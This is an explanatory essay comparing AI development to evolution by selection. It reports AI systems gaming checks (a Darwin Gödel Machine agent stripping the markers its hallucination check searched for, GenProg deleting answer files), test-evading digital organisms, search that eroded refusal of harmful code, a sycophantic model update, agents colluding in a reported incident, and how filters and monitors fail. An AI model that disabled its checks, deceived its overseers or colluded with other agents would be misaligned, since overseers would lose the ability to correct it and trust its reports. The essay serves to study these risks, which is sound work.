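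Another experiment used a program called AFlow to search for the best way of organising an agent's work on coding problems. After 20 rounds, the program had the agent produce three answers and choose among them. The agent then refused only 5.6% of requests for harmful code, down from 36.3%, although the new arrangement looked harmless. The choosing step tended to select the more detailed answer, so when the request was for malicious software, it could select a working program over a harmless imitation.

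Nobody had rewarded harmful code, but refusing harmful requests also earned no points during the search. Selection therefore did not preserve refusal, just as it does not preserve eyesight in fish that live in dark caves. The loss was a by-product of selection for something else, and it neither pleased the people choosing nor helped the agent spread.

Simple written instructions undid some of the damage. For the agents with memories, the researchers added a note that past experience was for reference only. For AFlow's agent, they added an instruction to consider safety to the selection step.

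| Agent | Measure | Before the change | After it | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with a growing memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent reorganised by AFlow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Agents given tempting histories | Actions against users or owners | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

These fixes came after the harm had appeared. Counting refusals in the score from the start would be closer to what a breeder does, but Shao and colleagues did not report testing this.

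### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine's design mostly supports Boudry's view that it is a breeder's tool, but one experiment with it shows how a bred agent can defeat the breeder's test.

The program in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) begins with one coding agent, built from a language model and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Only the agent's own code changes, not the model's weights. This code determines the agent's tools and how it approaches a task.

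In each round, the program picks a parent from its archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the records of its test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The program then tests the new agent on a few tasks, and tests it on more if it does well. An agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is poor. Any agent in the archive can become a parent, and the best agent in one run had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

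After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, which tests the ability to fix faults in real software. The original agent solved 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had developed more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. These changes also improved results when the researchers substituted a different language model, so the agents had not only adapted to one model.

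Zhang and colleagues chose the tests and the rule for picking parents, and the agents had no permission to change either. They found no sign of harmful behaviour in the main experiments, but in a side experiment an agent gained by defeating the check itself.

The side experiment studied a fault in which the language model wrote that it had run a tool, and even described the result, without running one. To detect this, the researchers put markers in the record of every real tool use. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool's output. Agents scored higher for avoiding such imitations, up to a maximum of 2.

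After 150 rounds, one agent had reached a score of 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another had a perfect score, but only because it had removed the markers the check searched for. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this sort of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

This is the clearest case among these studies of a trait that could spread against the selector's wishes. The program favoured high-scoring parents, so the agent improved its chances of having offspring by disabling the check. The researchers found the trick by inspecting the code, which would be much harder with thousands of agents or with changes to weights.

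According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents also lets agents edit the procedure for modifying agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all an agent's descendants. Scoring a lineage may favour agents that make good parents over agents that happen to score well once, much as scoring a family of hens does. But it would not expose a trick that the descendants inherited, because the trick would inflate all their scores.

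### A simulated population under test

These experiments followed a few models or one archive of agents. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated whole populations over many generations, without using language models. Each simulated model is a collection of what Eicher calls beliefs. Each belief has one number for its effect on the model's score in an alignment test and another for its true value to the world. Models with higher scores are more likely to have offspring, which inherit their beliefs.

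Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but has a negative true value. Nothing in the simulation lies or intends to mislead. If both numbers follow a bell curve centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

Here ρ is the correlation between test score and true value. It is 0 if the test gives no information about true value and 1 if the test measures true value perfectly. The share is 25% when ρ is 0, about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when ρ is 1.

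Selection on the score can raise the share of beliefs that are deceptive. Half of all beliefs lower the score, and none of those are deceptive. If selection removed that half and changed nothing else, the deceptive share would double, to 50% when ρ is 0 and about 20% when ρ is 0.8. In Eicher's simplest simulation, with ρ at 0, the share rose part of the way, to 34.7%. Deceptive beliefs gained share only because the test failed to remove them along with the other harmful ones.

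The strength of selection for high scores made little difference to the final share, which stayed between 19% and 21% across the settings Eicher tried. Strong selection mainly brought the population to its final state sooner. When he added mutation, strong selection pushed test scores much higher, while true value fell slightly.

In another version, beliefs came from three clusters, which he called benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied only 10% of the beliefs at the start, 31.8% of beliefs counted as deceptive at the end. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the final one also counts beliefs from the neutral cluster that happened to raise the score and do harm, and many of those were there from the start.

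Eicher also tried improving the test:

- Rewriting the questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and average true value fell.
- Gradually raising the correlation between score and true value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell too.
- Doing both, with mutation, cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, while test scores stayed about the same.

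The results depend heavily on two assumptions. In the version with three clusters, the benign and deceptive clusters have the same average effect on the test score, so the test can hardly distinguish them. Throughout the simulation, a belief's true value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the score, so the damage a model does never in itself makes people choose it less often. The simulation thus assumes that harmful traits can spread against the selectors' wishes, and models how far they spread. It is useful for comparing ways of improving a test, but it cannot show that real developers are selecting for deception.

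Boudry rejects the assumption that harm has no consequences. He argues that deception reduces a model's success because AI companies retrain models that deceive people and select against the behaviour in later versions. Companies will do this only if they notice the deception and have a reason to care.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model flattering them and praising obviously bad ideas. OpenAI noticed the problem and cared enough to begin restoring the previous version three days after the release.

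OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

Before release, the update did well on automated tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The company later said it would treat behavioural problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a release.

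The flattery pleased many of the users whose ratings helped to select it, at least when they clicked. OpenAI did not want those ratings to reward flattery, so from the company's side it had spread against the selector's wishes. The users did not intend to produce a flattering model either. Each was rating a single answer, and the training combined millions of these ratings into a change that reached everyone.

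The episode supports Boudry's view that companies select against bad behaviour once it becomes embarrassing. But the flattery was easy to see, and anyone could post a screenshot of it. OpenAI had also kept the old weights and ran the new ones on its own servers, so it could replace the model for all users at once. A poultry breeder who discovers a mistake after several generations cannot go back in this way, because the earlier flock is gone.

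## How AI traits vary and are passed on

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering changed the model for every user, and withdrawing the update did too. A mutation, by contrast, starts by accident in one cell and becomes common only if that cell leaves more descendants than its neighbours. The biology of tumours and selfish genes mostly assumes this kind of variation, so how well it applies to AI depends on how AI systems come to differ from one another and which differences later versions keep.

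### Accidents and aimed changes

Mutations are rare, and a mutation is no more likely to happen because it would be useful. Boudry and Friederich report that a cell copying its DNA initially gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, but that proofreading and repair correct most of these errors. In eukaryotic cells, the type found in animals, plants and fungi, they put the final rate at no more than about 10⁻¹⁰ per base pair (one letter of DNA and its partner) per generation. A human cell copies about 6 billion base pairs when it divides, so at this rate it would gain at most 0.6 new mutations per division. But a body needs tens of trillions of divisions to grow, so even at a tenth of that rate, nearly every possible one-letter error would turn up in some cell.

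Computers hardly ever copy a weights file wrongly, and they can check the copy against the original. Almost all variation among AI systems therefore comes from changes that a person or a program makes on purpose. In fine-tuning, the training program measures how far the model's answers fall short of a target. It then works out which way each weight would have to move to reduce this error, and moves it slightly:

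new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Here the slope is how fast the error rises as that weight increases. In a model with N weights, a small random change of the same overall size typically alters the error by only about 1/√N as much, or about 1/32,000 for a billion weights, and half the time it makes the error worse. Evolution makes up for this by trying enormous numbers of variants, which fine-tuning does not need to do.

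Fine-tuning is directed only towards the aims the developer has set. It can also change behaviour that the data and scoring don't cover, in ways nobody intended.

Fine-tuning is one of several ways in which AI systems come to differ:

| Source of change | What changes | What directs it | Whether the next version has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation | Usually one or a few letters of DNA | Nothing | Yes, if the mutated cell leaves descendants |
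| Fine-tuning | Many or all of the weights, or a small added set | The developer's data and scoring | Yes, if the developer builds on those weights |
| Prompt edit | The instructions | A developer, a user or the agent | Only if someone, or some program, carries the text over |
| Memory | Saved notes and files | The agent, usually in response to feedback | Only if new instances can read the same files |
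| Model merging | The weights of two or more models, combined into one | Whoever picks the models and the proportions | Yes, with a mixture from every parent |
| Training on another model's output | The weights of the model in training | The developer picks the data, but may not notice every trait it carries | Yes, if the developer builds on those weights |

The simplest merge is an average of two parent models' weights. Each weight in the new model is a × w₁ + (1 − a) × w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the matching weights in the two parents and a is a proportion the developer chooses. The parents usually come from the same base model, because otherwise their weights don't correspond.

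How prompts and memory are inherited depends on how the developer sets up the system. *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots* describes the same choice in robotics. Each simulated robot inherits a controller, the program that moves its body, and improves it through practice. Inheritance is Darwinian if the robot's offspring receive the original controller, and Lamarckian if they receive the improved one. The latter is named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on what they acquire during life. A developer makes this choice when deciding whether an agent's notes will outlast the session.

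### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces parents and offspring among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of the smaller families descends from Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, and has 147 members across five generations. The original model has 18 direct offspring, five fine-tuned and 13 compressed. Only two of the fine-tuned models, and none of the compressed ones, have offspring of their own.

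Laufer and colleagues compared the models' documentation and public labels, such as licences, languages and tasks. Fine-tuned models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, so the labels show heredity. But two offspring of the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent.

Random mutation would have the opposite effect, making siblings less alike than parent and offspring. Suppose a label has two possible values, and each offspring independently has a chance m of differing from its parent. An offspring matches its parent with probability 1 − m. Two offspring of the same parent match if both keep the parent's value or both change it, which has probability (1 − m)² + m². If m is 0.15, parent and offspring match 85% of the time and siblings match 74.5% of the time. Siblings are more alike than parent and offspring only if m is above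 one half.

Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes are frequent and tend to go in the same direction, but the labels they studied individually changed in well under half of cases. The licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 inheritances and the task in 23%. The similarity between siblings probably comes from other labels that change more often, or from changes concentrated in particular families. For example, one user might publish 20 versions of a model with the same new tags.

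The direction of change is easier to establish. The best ranking of licences puts 84% of licence changes in the same direction, whereas no ranking would put much more than half in the same direction if the changes were random. Models tended to move from restrictive licences, such as Google's and Meta's own, to permissive ones, sometimes apparently against the parent's terms. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, but derivatives most often switch to licences with no such rule. Derivatives also tended to list fewer languages than their parents, usually keeping English, and to have documentation about half as long.

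These trends presumably follow the wishes of the people who make derivatives, so the overall direction is not blind, even though no single person chose it. The study has an important limit because people type in the labels, and a fine-tuned model can keep all its parent's labels and still behave very differently. It also makes no sense to compare a 15% chance of a new licence with a mutation rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per base pair, since a licence is a whole trait and a base pair is a single position among billions in a genome.

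Merges, which mix model lineages as sex mixes biological ones, were much rarer than other kinds of derivative. Ågren and Clark observed that a selfish gene tends to die out in a lineage that never mixes with others. If AI systems passed on only their weights, the rarity of merges would keep most harmful traits within one model family.

### Cats in a list of numbers

A model trained on another model's output can also acquire its traits. The student model learns to imitate its teacher's text, so it picks up the teacher's style, opinions and mistakes. Developers can at least read the text before they use it.

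Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them, so reading the data may not reveal what it passes on. They called this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers prompt a teacher model to show some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on this output, which never mentions cats. The student sometimes names cats as its favourite animal and makes cat puns. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Other researchers have found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

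The teacher model's obsession with cats came from its prompt and would have ended with the session. Training on the teacher's numbers made the obsession part of the student's weights, which later versions can inherit. This is accidental Lamarckian inheritance, since whoever chose the numbers as training data need not have known about the obsession. A filter that searched the data for signs of the trait would find none.

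Cloud and colleagues did not see this hidden transfer when the teacher and student had different base models. It may therefore happen mainly between related models, whereas ordinary imitation can pass traits between any model families.

The cause of the effect is disputed. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights, called an adapter. If this is right, developers could avoid the problem by retraining all the weights, but many use LoRA because full retraining costs more. The explanation is hard to check for the OpenAI models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

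Traits can also pass through the public text that developers use to train base models. *Instrumental succession* compares this training to Lamarckian inheritance, because habits of speech that are common among people become part of the model. Some of that text now comes from AI systems, so one company's model may pass on habits to another's without either company intending it. Boudry and Friederich use "oblique" for inheritance from members of an older generation other than the parents.

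### Agents that edit their own instructions

An agent's **harness** consists of its prompts, memory, tools and the program that connects them to the model. Karten and colleagues' Continual Harness (2026) lets an agent revise its own harness during a run. It alternates between acting and refinement, according to *Adaptive Auto-Harness* (2026). Rana and Singh add that it can combine these edits with updates to the model's weights, without restarting the agent's environment.

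In *Prime Agent* (2026), which uses Continual Harness, the agent can request an edit, or a separate model call can review recent events and propose one. The program records the reason for each edit and keeps earlier versions, so someone can undo a bad change. The agent can't alter its base prompt.

In this design, a new note, skill or other entry normally lasts for one session unless it is explicitly requested as "global". This is rather like the separate germ line in animals, where a change in a liver cell isn't passed to offspring. But the records of what agents did can also serve as training data for later models, so a habit that began as a note in one session could in principle end up in the next model's weights, even if nobody made the note global.

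An agent's skills and rules can change between tasks while its weights stay fixed, so these changes don't require a new generation of models. A new skill or rule may interfere with an old one, so *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) proposes checking that each change preserves the agent's earlier abilities before committing to it. This process resembles selective breeding, except that it selects among edits to one agent instead of among agents.

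*Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent correct its own lessons. After each task, the system uses the record of what happened to revise the notes the agent consulted. In tests with three language models on three benchmarks, it worked better than other ways of using memory and corrected lessons that were outdated or too general. It might not have helped the customer service agent that Shao and colleagues studied, which learned to give unreasonable refunds because customers rated them highly. Feedback can correct a lesson only if it shows that the lesson was wrong, and the high ratings reinforced this one.

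### When every copy changes at once

Population genetics usually follows a new mutation from a single carrier. In one standard model, the population stays at a fixed size N, and at each step one individual reproduces and one dies. A mutant that reproduces r times as fast as the others will take over the whole population with probability

P = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

If r is 1.1 and N is 1,000, P is about 9%, so even a mutant with a 10% advantage usually dies out by chance. If r is 0.9, a mutant almost never takes over.

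When a company updates a model that runs on its own servers, it replaces the weights behind all its instances, so a trait that none of them had before can appear in every one at once. This can happen whether r is above or below 1, because the trait spreads through the company's decision, not through competition among instances.

After the update, all instances have identical weights, so selection has no weight differences to act on. The closest biological counterpart is a mutation in a fertilised egg, which every cell of the body inherits. A tumour is a poor comparison because it begins as one defecting cell among cooperators.

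Correlated change also makes it more likely that many instances will misbehave at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances and each has a 1% chance of misbehaving. If the chances are independent, about ten will misbehave, and the number will rarely be above 17. If instead the misbehavior depends on a single fault that has a 1% chance of being in an update shared by all the instances, there is a 99% chance that none will misbehave and a 1% chance that all of them will. The average is ten in both cases. A company that looks for instances behaving differently from the rest might find the ten, but it would miss the shared fault because all the instances would behave the same way.

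The thousand agents might not be defectors in the biological sense either. If they all behave the same way, none of them gains at the others' expense, and the harm falls on users, the company or the public.

The theory of rare mutants remains useful where different versions run side by side. A company may try an update on a few users before releasing it to everyone. Instances with the same weights may have different notes, and a note can start with one agent and spread to others. Derivatives of open models do not change when the original developer releases a new version, so old and new compete for users. But a fault in the base model may survive in thousands of its derivatives, so they are still correlated.

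### Weaker selection or faster adaptation

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is less Darwinian partly because developers can redesign systems completely and borrow from competitors. Borrowing mixes traits across lineages, and natural selection then "loses traction". They think the same is true when AI systems redesign themselves.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider the same features a reason for alarm. Their account, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises it, is that evolving AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming". Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) suggests, for example, that a language model could predict what it needs to copy itself and survive, then find suitable code and add it. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up genes for antibiotic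 resistance from unrelated bacteria. The three researchers also compare this process to cancer, according to The Brighter Side of News, because tumours can exploit developmental programs already in the body's genome.

The two sides are mostly making claims about different things. Boudry and Friederich's claim is about how much of the outcome selection explains, while Müller and colleagues' is about how fast the population can change. The Price equation can separate the two if it includes the term for changes between parent and offspring that biologists often set to zero:

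mean W × Δz = Cov(W_i, z_i) + E(W_i × d_i)

Here z_i is system i's value for some trait, W_i is its number of successors, and d_i is the average difference in that trait between those successors and system i. Δz is the change in the population's average. The covariance measures selection, and the last term measures how the trait changes from one version to the next. The last term is usually small when mutation is blind, but for AI it may be larger than the covariance.

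Suppose that ten of 100 agents are selfish, and that each selfish agent has 1.2 successors while each of the others has one. Whether the trait spreads then depends mainly on what happens between versions:

| What happens between versions | Selfish share in the next generation |
|---|---|
| The trait passes on unchanged | 11.8% |
| Retraining removes it from half of the selfish agents' successors | 5.9% |
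| One in 20 of the other agents' successors picks it up from shared text | 16.2% |

Selection adds the same 1.8 percentage points in each case, less than the 5.9 points that retraining subtracts or the 4.4 that shared text adds. So Boudry and Friederich are right that selection may explain little of how AI changes. But weaker selection is reassuring only if the people or programs making the changes aim to make systems safe and can tell whether they are. Müller and colleagues are right that directed change can be fast, but that would also let developers remove faults quickly. Their worst case requires AI systems to direct the changes towards their own survival. The agents in Continual Harness and similar systems instead revise themselves to do better at tasks that people set, although an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did better by disabling a check.

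Horizontal transfer also creates a problem that Boudry and Friederich's picture of tangled branches can hide. Whole AI systems may no longer form clear lineages, but a prompt, an adapter or a note can still have one. These smaller units can be selfish in the way genes are. Suppose a note wastes computing time, so that agents carrying it leave a fraction s fewer successors, but each carrier's successors also pass it to an average of b other agents per generation. While the note is rare, it spreads if

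(1 − s) × (1 + b) > 1

If the note reduces its carriers' number of successors by 20%, b has to be above 0.25. If the note could not move between agents, it would disappear. Tangled lineages may therefore make selfish whole systems less likely to evolve and selfish pieces of text or code more likely to.

Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes retrained models as "persistence without descent", which suggests that some AI systems may not form a population at all. A retrained model can improve for years without having offspring. If a company offers one current model and replaces it every few months, the result is more like a single system under revision than a population. No variant inside the model can outbreed the others, and Rainey calls the process non-Darwinian.

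This describes the models customers see better than it describes development, when a developer may train many candidates and discard most of them. It also fits open models poorly, because old versions stay in use beside their descendants. Whether a retrained model has persisted or reproduced depends largely on what happens to the previous version. If the new version fully replaces the old one, the model has changed, but if both remain in use and people copy one more than the other, they form a small population that selection can act on.

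### Spread without generations

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a test of whether agents can come to misbehave together without any of this selection. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined in the misbehavior.

Recruitment by message could produce numbers like these quickly, without copying or changing any weights. If each participant recruited one more agent per round, a group that started with one agent would have 512 members after nine rounds and 1,024 after ten. The agents also had ample opportunity to influence one another, with an average of nearly 60 messages and files per agent.

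But the totals do not show that messages caused agents to join. Agents with the same weights and similar tasks might have decided separately to join, in which case their behaviour would be correlated without having spread. If participation spread by message, agents should have joined after reading what earlier participants wrote, and agents that read little should have joined less often. If shared weights were the cause, reading should have made little difference. The roughly 500 agents that stayed out suggest that weights alone did not determine which agents joined, though chance or differences in their tasks could also explain this.

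Under either explanation, the incident was not Darwinian by Boudry and Friederich's standard, because it involved one set of agents and no gradual build-up over generations. They say explicitly that their argument does not rule out other catastrophes, and they do not claim that such events are harmless.

Selection may still have acted on the messages. If agents repeated some messages more than others and altered them, the messages varied, were inherited and differed in success, even though the agents had no offspring. Rainey notes that new practices in human culture spread like this, passing between groups through social learning much faster than genes could. Testing the idea would require tracing which messages agents copied and checking whether the most copied ones also persuaded agents to join.

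The incident resembles collusion more than a tumour. The agents directed their joint activity at an outside company, and there is no sign in the numbers that participants gained at the expense of the agents that stayed out. How the behaviour spread would still matter to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. If it spread through messages, shutting down the 700 participants but leaving their messages in place would not remove it, because the next agents to read them could adopt it.

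## Whether designed suppressors hold

Besides shutting down misbehaving agents, a developer can read the records of what they did, retrain the model behind them, restore a saved version or withdraw the product. A body has none of these other options against a tumour. Its suppressors (the mechanisms that prevent, detect or remove defectors) evolved by trial and error, and it cannot return to its state before the first harmful mutation.

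However, animals' suppressors have been tested over hundreds of millions of years, while most safeguards on AI agents are a few years old at most. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warn that imperfect controls breed resistance, as antibiotics do. In a passage Boudry quotes, they make an exception only for control that is "100% efficient".

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a population contains 1,000 defectors, and a filter can detect all but one of them. In each round, the filter removes 99% of those it can detect.

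| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable defectors | 999 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Undetectable defectors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Undetectable share of all defectors | 0.1% | 9.1% | 90.9% |

The filter has cut the total number of defectors from 1,000 to about one. Undetectable defectors are now a larger share of that total because nearly all the others have been removed, though their number has not grown. This becomes a problem if the survivors are the parents of the next population, because their descendants will inherit whatever let them through, and the same filter will remove almost none of them.

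Bacteria in a treated infection meet this condition, and the resistant few then have the space and food to themselves. A company's agents differ if most of them are not defectors. Suppose the population above also includes 99,000 agents that cooperate. They fill most of the places the filter empties, and if the undetectable defector has no other advantage, its descendants will stay at about one in 99,000. If it leaves 1.2 copies for every copy a cooperator leaves, its descendants need about 63 rounds to reach half the population. That is plenty of time to build a better filter if each round takes weeks, but not if each takes a few minutes.

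Tighter control makes evasion more valuable, as Müller and colleagues argue, but it also leaves fewer chances for evasion to arise. Suppose one in every 10,000 new copies can evade a control. If people wipe out a population after it has made 400 copies, the chance that at least one copy evades the control is about 4%. If they wipe it out after 10,000 copies, the chance is about 63%. An imperfect control can therefore eliminate a population before resistance appears, which is how antibiotics cure many infections.

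Developers can also break the chain of descent by discarding the survivors and starting again from a version saved before the defectors appeared. Suppose half of all training runs produce a fault the tests will catch, 1% produce a fault they will miss, and the rest produce a sound model. If the developer starts afresh after every failed test, the model that finally passes has about a 2% chance of a hidden fault, however many attempts it takes. If the developer instead keeps training the failed model until it passes, each attempt builds on the last, and the risk can grow with every round.

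Restarting from a saved version works only if that version is clean, and the developer has to judge that with the same tests. Retraining on the same data with the same scoring may reproduce the fault. Restoring old weights also leaves the agents' shared notes and messages in place.

### Kill switches in modified microbes

Engineered biology offers a closer test than antibiotics because people design the suppressor, as they do for AI agents. Biologists who modify bacteria or yeast often want the cells to die if they leave the laboratory or factory, so they build in a **kill switch**, a set of genes that destroys the cell under certain conditions. *Microbiome and Human Health* describes an early one, which Molin and colleagues made in 1987. It used a bacterial gene called *hok*, whose product fatally damages the cell membrane. The amino acid tryptophan kept the gene switched off, so the bacteria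 died where tryptophan was scarce.

Another method makes the cells depend on a nutrient that is rare in nature. *Biocontainment efficacy redefined* reports that combining several growth-limiting methods can reduce escapes to one cell in 10¹⁰. The US National Institutes of Health suggest a limit of one in 10⁸. *From domination to partnership* reports a rate of about one in 10¹¹ for the best circuit tested in a laboratory. These rates are very low, but a litre of dense bacterial culture holds roughly 10¹² cells.

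| Containment | Escape rate | Expected survivors among 10¹² cells |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested US limit | 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 |
| Several methods combined | 10⁻¹⁰ | 100 |
| Best laboratory circuit | 10⁻¹¹ | 10 |

The comparison is rough. *Towards the development of a CRISPR-Cas9 based kill switch for Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, a study of baker's yeast, notes that researchers report escapes under several names and have no standard way of measuring them. But no plausible correction would bring the number of survivors in a large population to zero. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* concludes that in populations as large as those released in a field, some mutants will almost certainly escape a switch controlled by a single gene.

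The switch can also fail before anyone needs it. According to *Genetically stable kill-switch using “demon and angel” expression construct of essential genes*, most kill switches contain toxic genes that stay slightly active even when switched off. This slows the cell's growth, so a mutant with a broken switch outgrows its neighbours. If one cell in 10⁸ has a broken switch and its descendants grow 10% faster per generation, they will make up half the culture after about 190 generations, or four days at one division every half hour. Biotechnologists limit the damage by starting each batch from frozen stock, just as a developer can start again from saved weights.

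An AI safeguard is vulnerable in the same way if it lowers the agent's score. The coding agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment stopped refusing most of the harmful requests it had previously refused during a search that did not reward refusing. A monitor that runs on a separate computer burdens the agent it watches much less, so selection is less likely to favour agents without one.

### Stacking safeguards

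Biologists guard against escape mutants mainly through redundancy. *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes* describes two switches for a harmless gut bacterium. One responds to a chemical, and the other also responds to a drop in temperature, so it kills bacteria as they leave the body. The researchers duplicated parts of the switches and weakened a stress response that can raise the mutation rate. They also added a closely related strain to compete with any escape mutants for the same place in the gut. Both switches killed the bacteria efficiently in mice.

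Like the 99,000 cooperators in the filter example, the competing strain stops escapees from having the space to themselves. The duplicated parts help because two failures are much less likely than one. If each of two independent switches fails in one cell per million, both fail in one cell per 10¹². But if they share a part, and a mutation breaks that part in one cell per 10⁸, both fail in about one cell per 10⁸, or 10,000 times as often. Many of the newer switches rely on Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA wherever a guide molecule directs it. Cells have escaped such switches through mutations in the guide, the target and Cas9 itself.

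AI companies stack safeguards too. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists safety training, behavioural tests, automated code review and monitoring of the model's reasoning as complementary layers. Together, these layers protect more if they fail for different reasons. Two monitors running on the same base model, for example, may well miss the same things.

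Microbes are a poor guide to how AI systems lose safeguards, because microbes lose their kill switches by accident. An AI system is unlikely to lose a built-in safeguard that way, since computers copy weights almost perfectly. But a person can deliberately remove it, and so can an agent with permission to edit its own files. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* gives the example of a list of permitted actions that an agent can add to. An accidental failure rate of one in 10⁸ would not protect against that. A microbe's kill switch has to sit in the genome, where it can mutate, but developers can put most of their controls where the agent has no access.

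An organism that escapes its suppressor may also fail to spread. *From domination to partnership* notes that in the few large field releases of engineered bacteria, the bacteria declined quickly or merged into the local microbial community, and nobody found any ecological disruption. These bacteria still had to compete with wild microbes, just as an escaped AI system would have to find computers to run on faster than people removed its copies.

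### Organisms that stopped for the test

A kill switch acts when conditions change, while most AI safeguards depend on a test run beforehand. The clearest evidence that blind selection can defeat such a test is an anecdote in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, self-copying programs much like those in Tierra, coped with harmful mutations at high mutation rates. He did not want them to evolve faster copying in the meantime.

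Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed level at first but later began to rise. He found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so fast copiers passed the test.

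He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the ordinary one. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. Performing certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms now performed them only some of the time. A mutant that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. If it passed, it could copy itself faster about half the time in the ordinary environment.

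More tests would have reduced the advantage of this. The mutant that performs the task half the time passes ten tests in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. One that performs it a tenth of the time passes all ten about 35% of the time, but it gains much less from the task. Ofria instead solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent while the organisms were running, and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

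The episode bears directly on Boudry and Friederich's charge of circularity, that a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Ofria's organisms had no motives and could not understand the test. Any mutant that happened to react differently to the test inputs survived, and its descendants inherited the reaction. A Darwinian process thus built up a forbidden trait while someone was actively selecting against it, which Boudry and Friederich knew no good reason to expect. But these organisms copied themselves, survivors were the parents of each new generation, and a program automatically tested every mutant. Few AI systems now develop under all three conditions.

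Another anecdote shows how one defector can disable a suppressor for everyone. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by breeding changes to its code, scored candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, which gave it and all its peers perfect scores. The researchers noticed because so many perfect solutions appeared at once and the programs were plainly still broken.

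Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, partly because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how often tests fail like this. In most of the stories, the researchers noticed the problem and fixed it, sometimes after several attempts. They could safely fail several times because the programs were confined to a computer.

### Automated repair of ten failures

The best recent evidence that developers can train faults out of AI models is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the study, AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants).

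Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on one failure at a time. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a method, and trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results and build on them, and they carried on for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

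share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The program combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% and a geometric mean of zero, so agents can't win by excelling on one benchmark and ignoring the others. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

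Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Those scores alone would be weak evidence, since the agents were trying to raise them. So Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, using the operating system to block access. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

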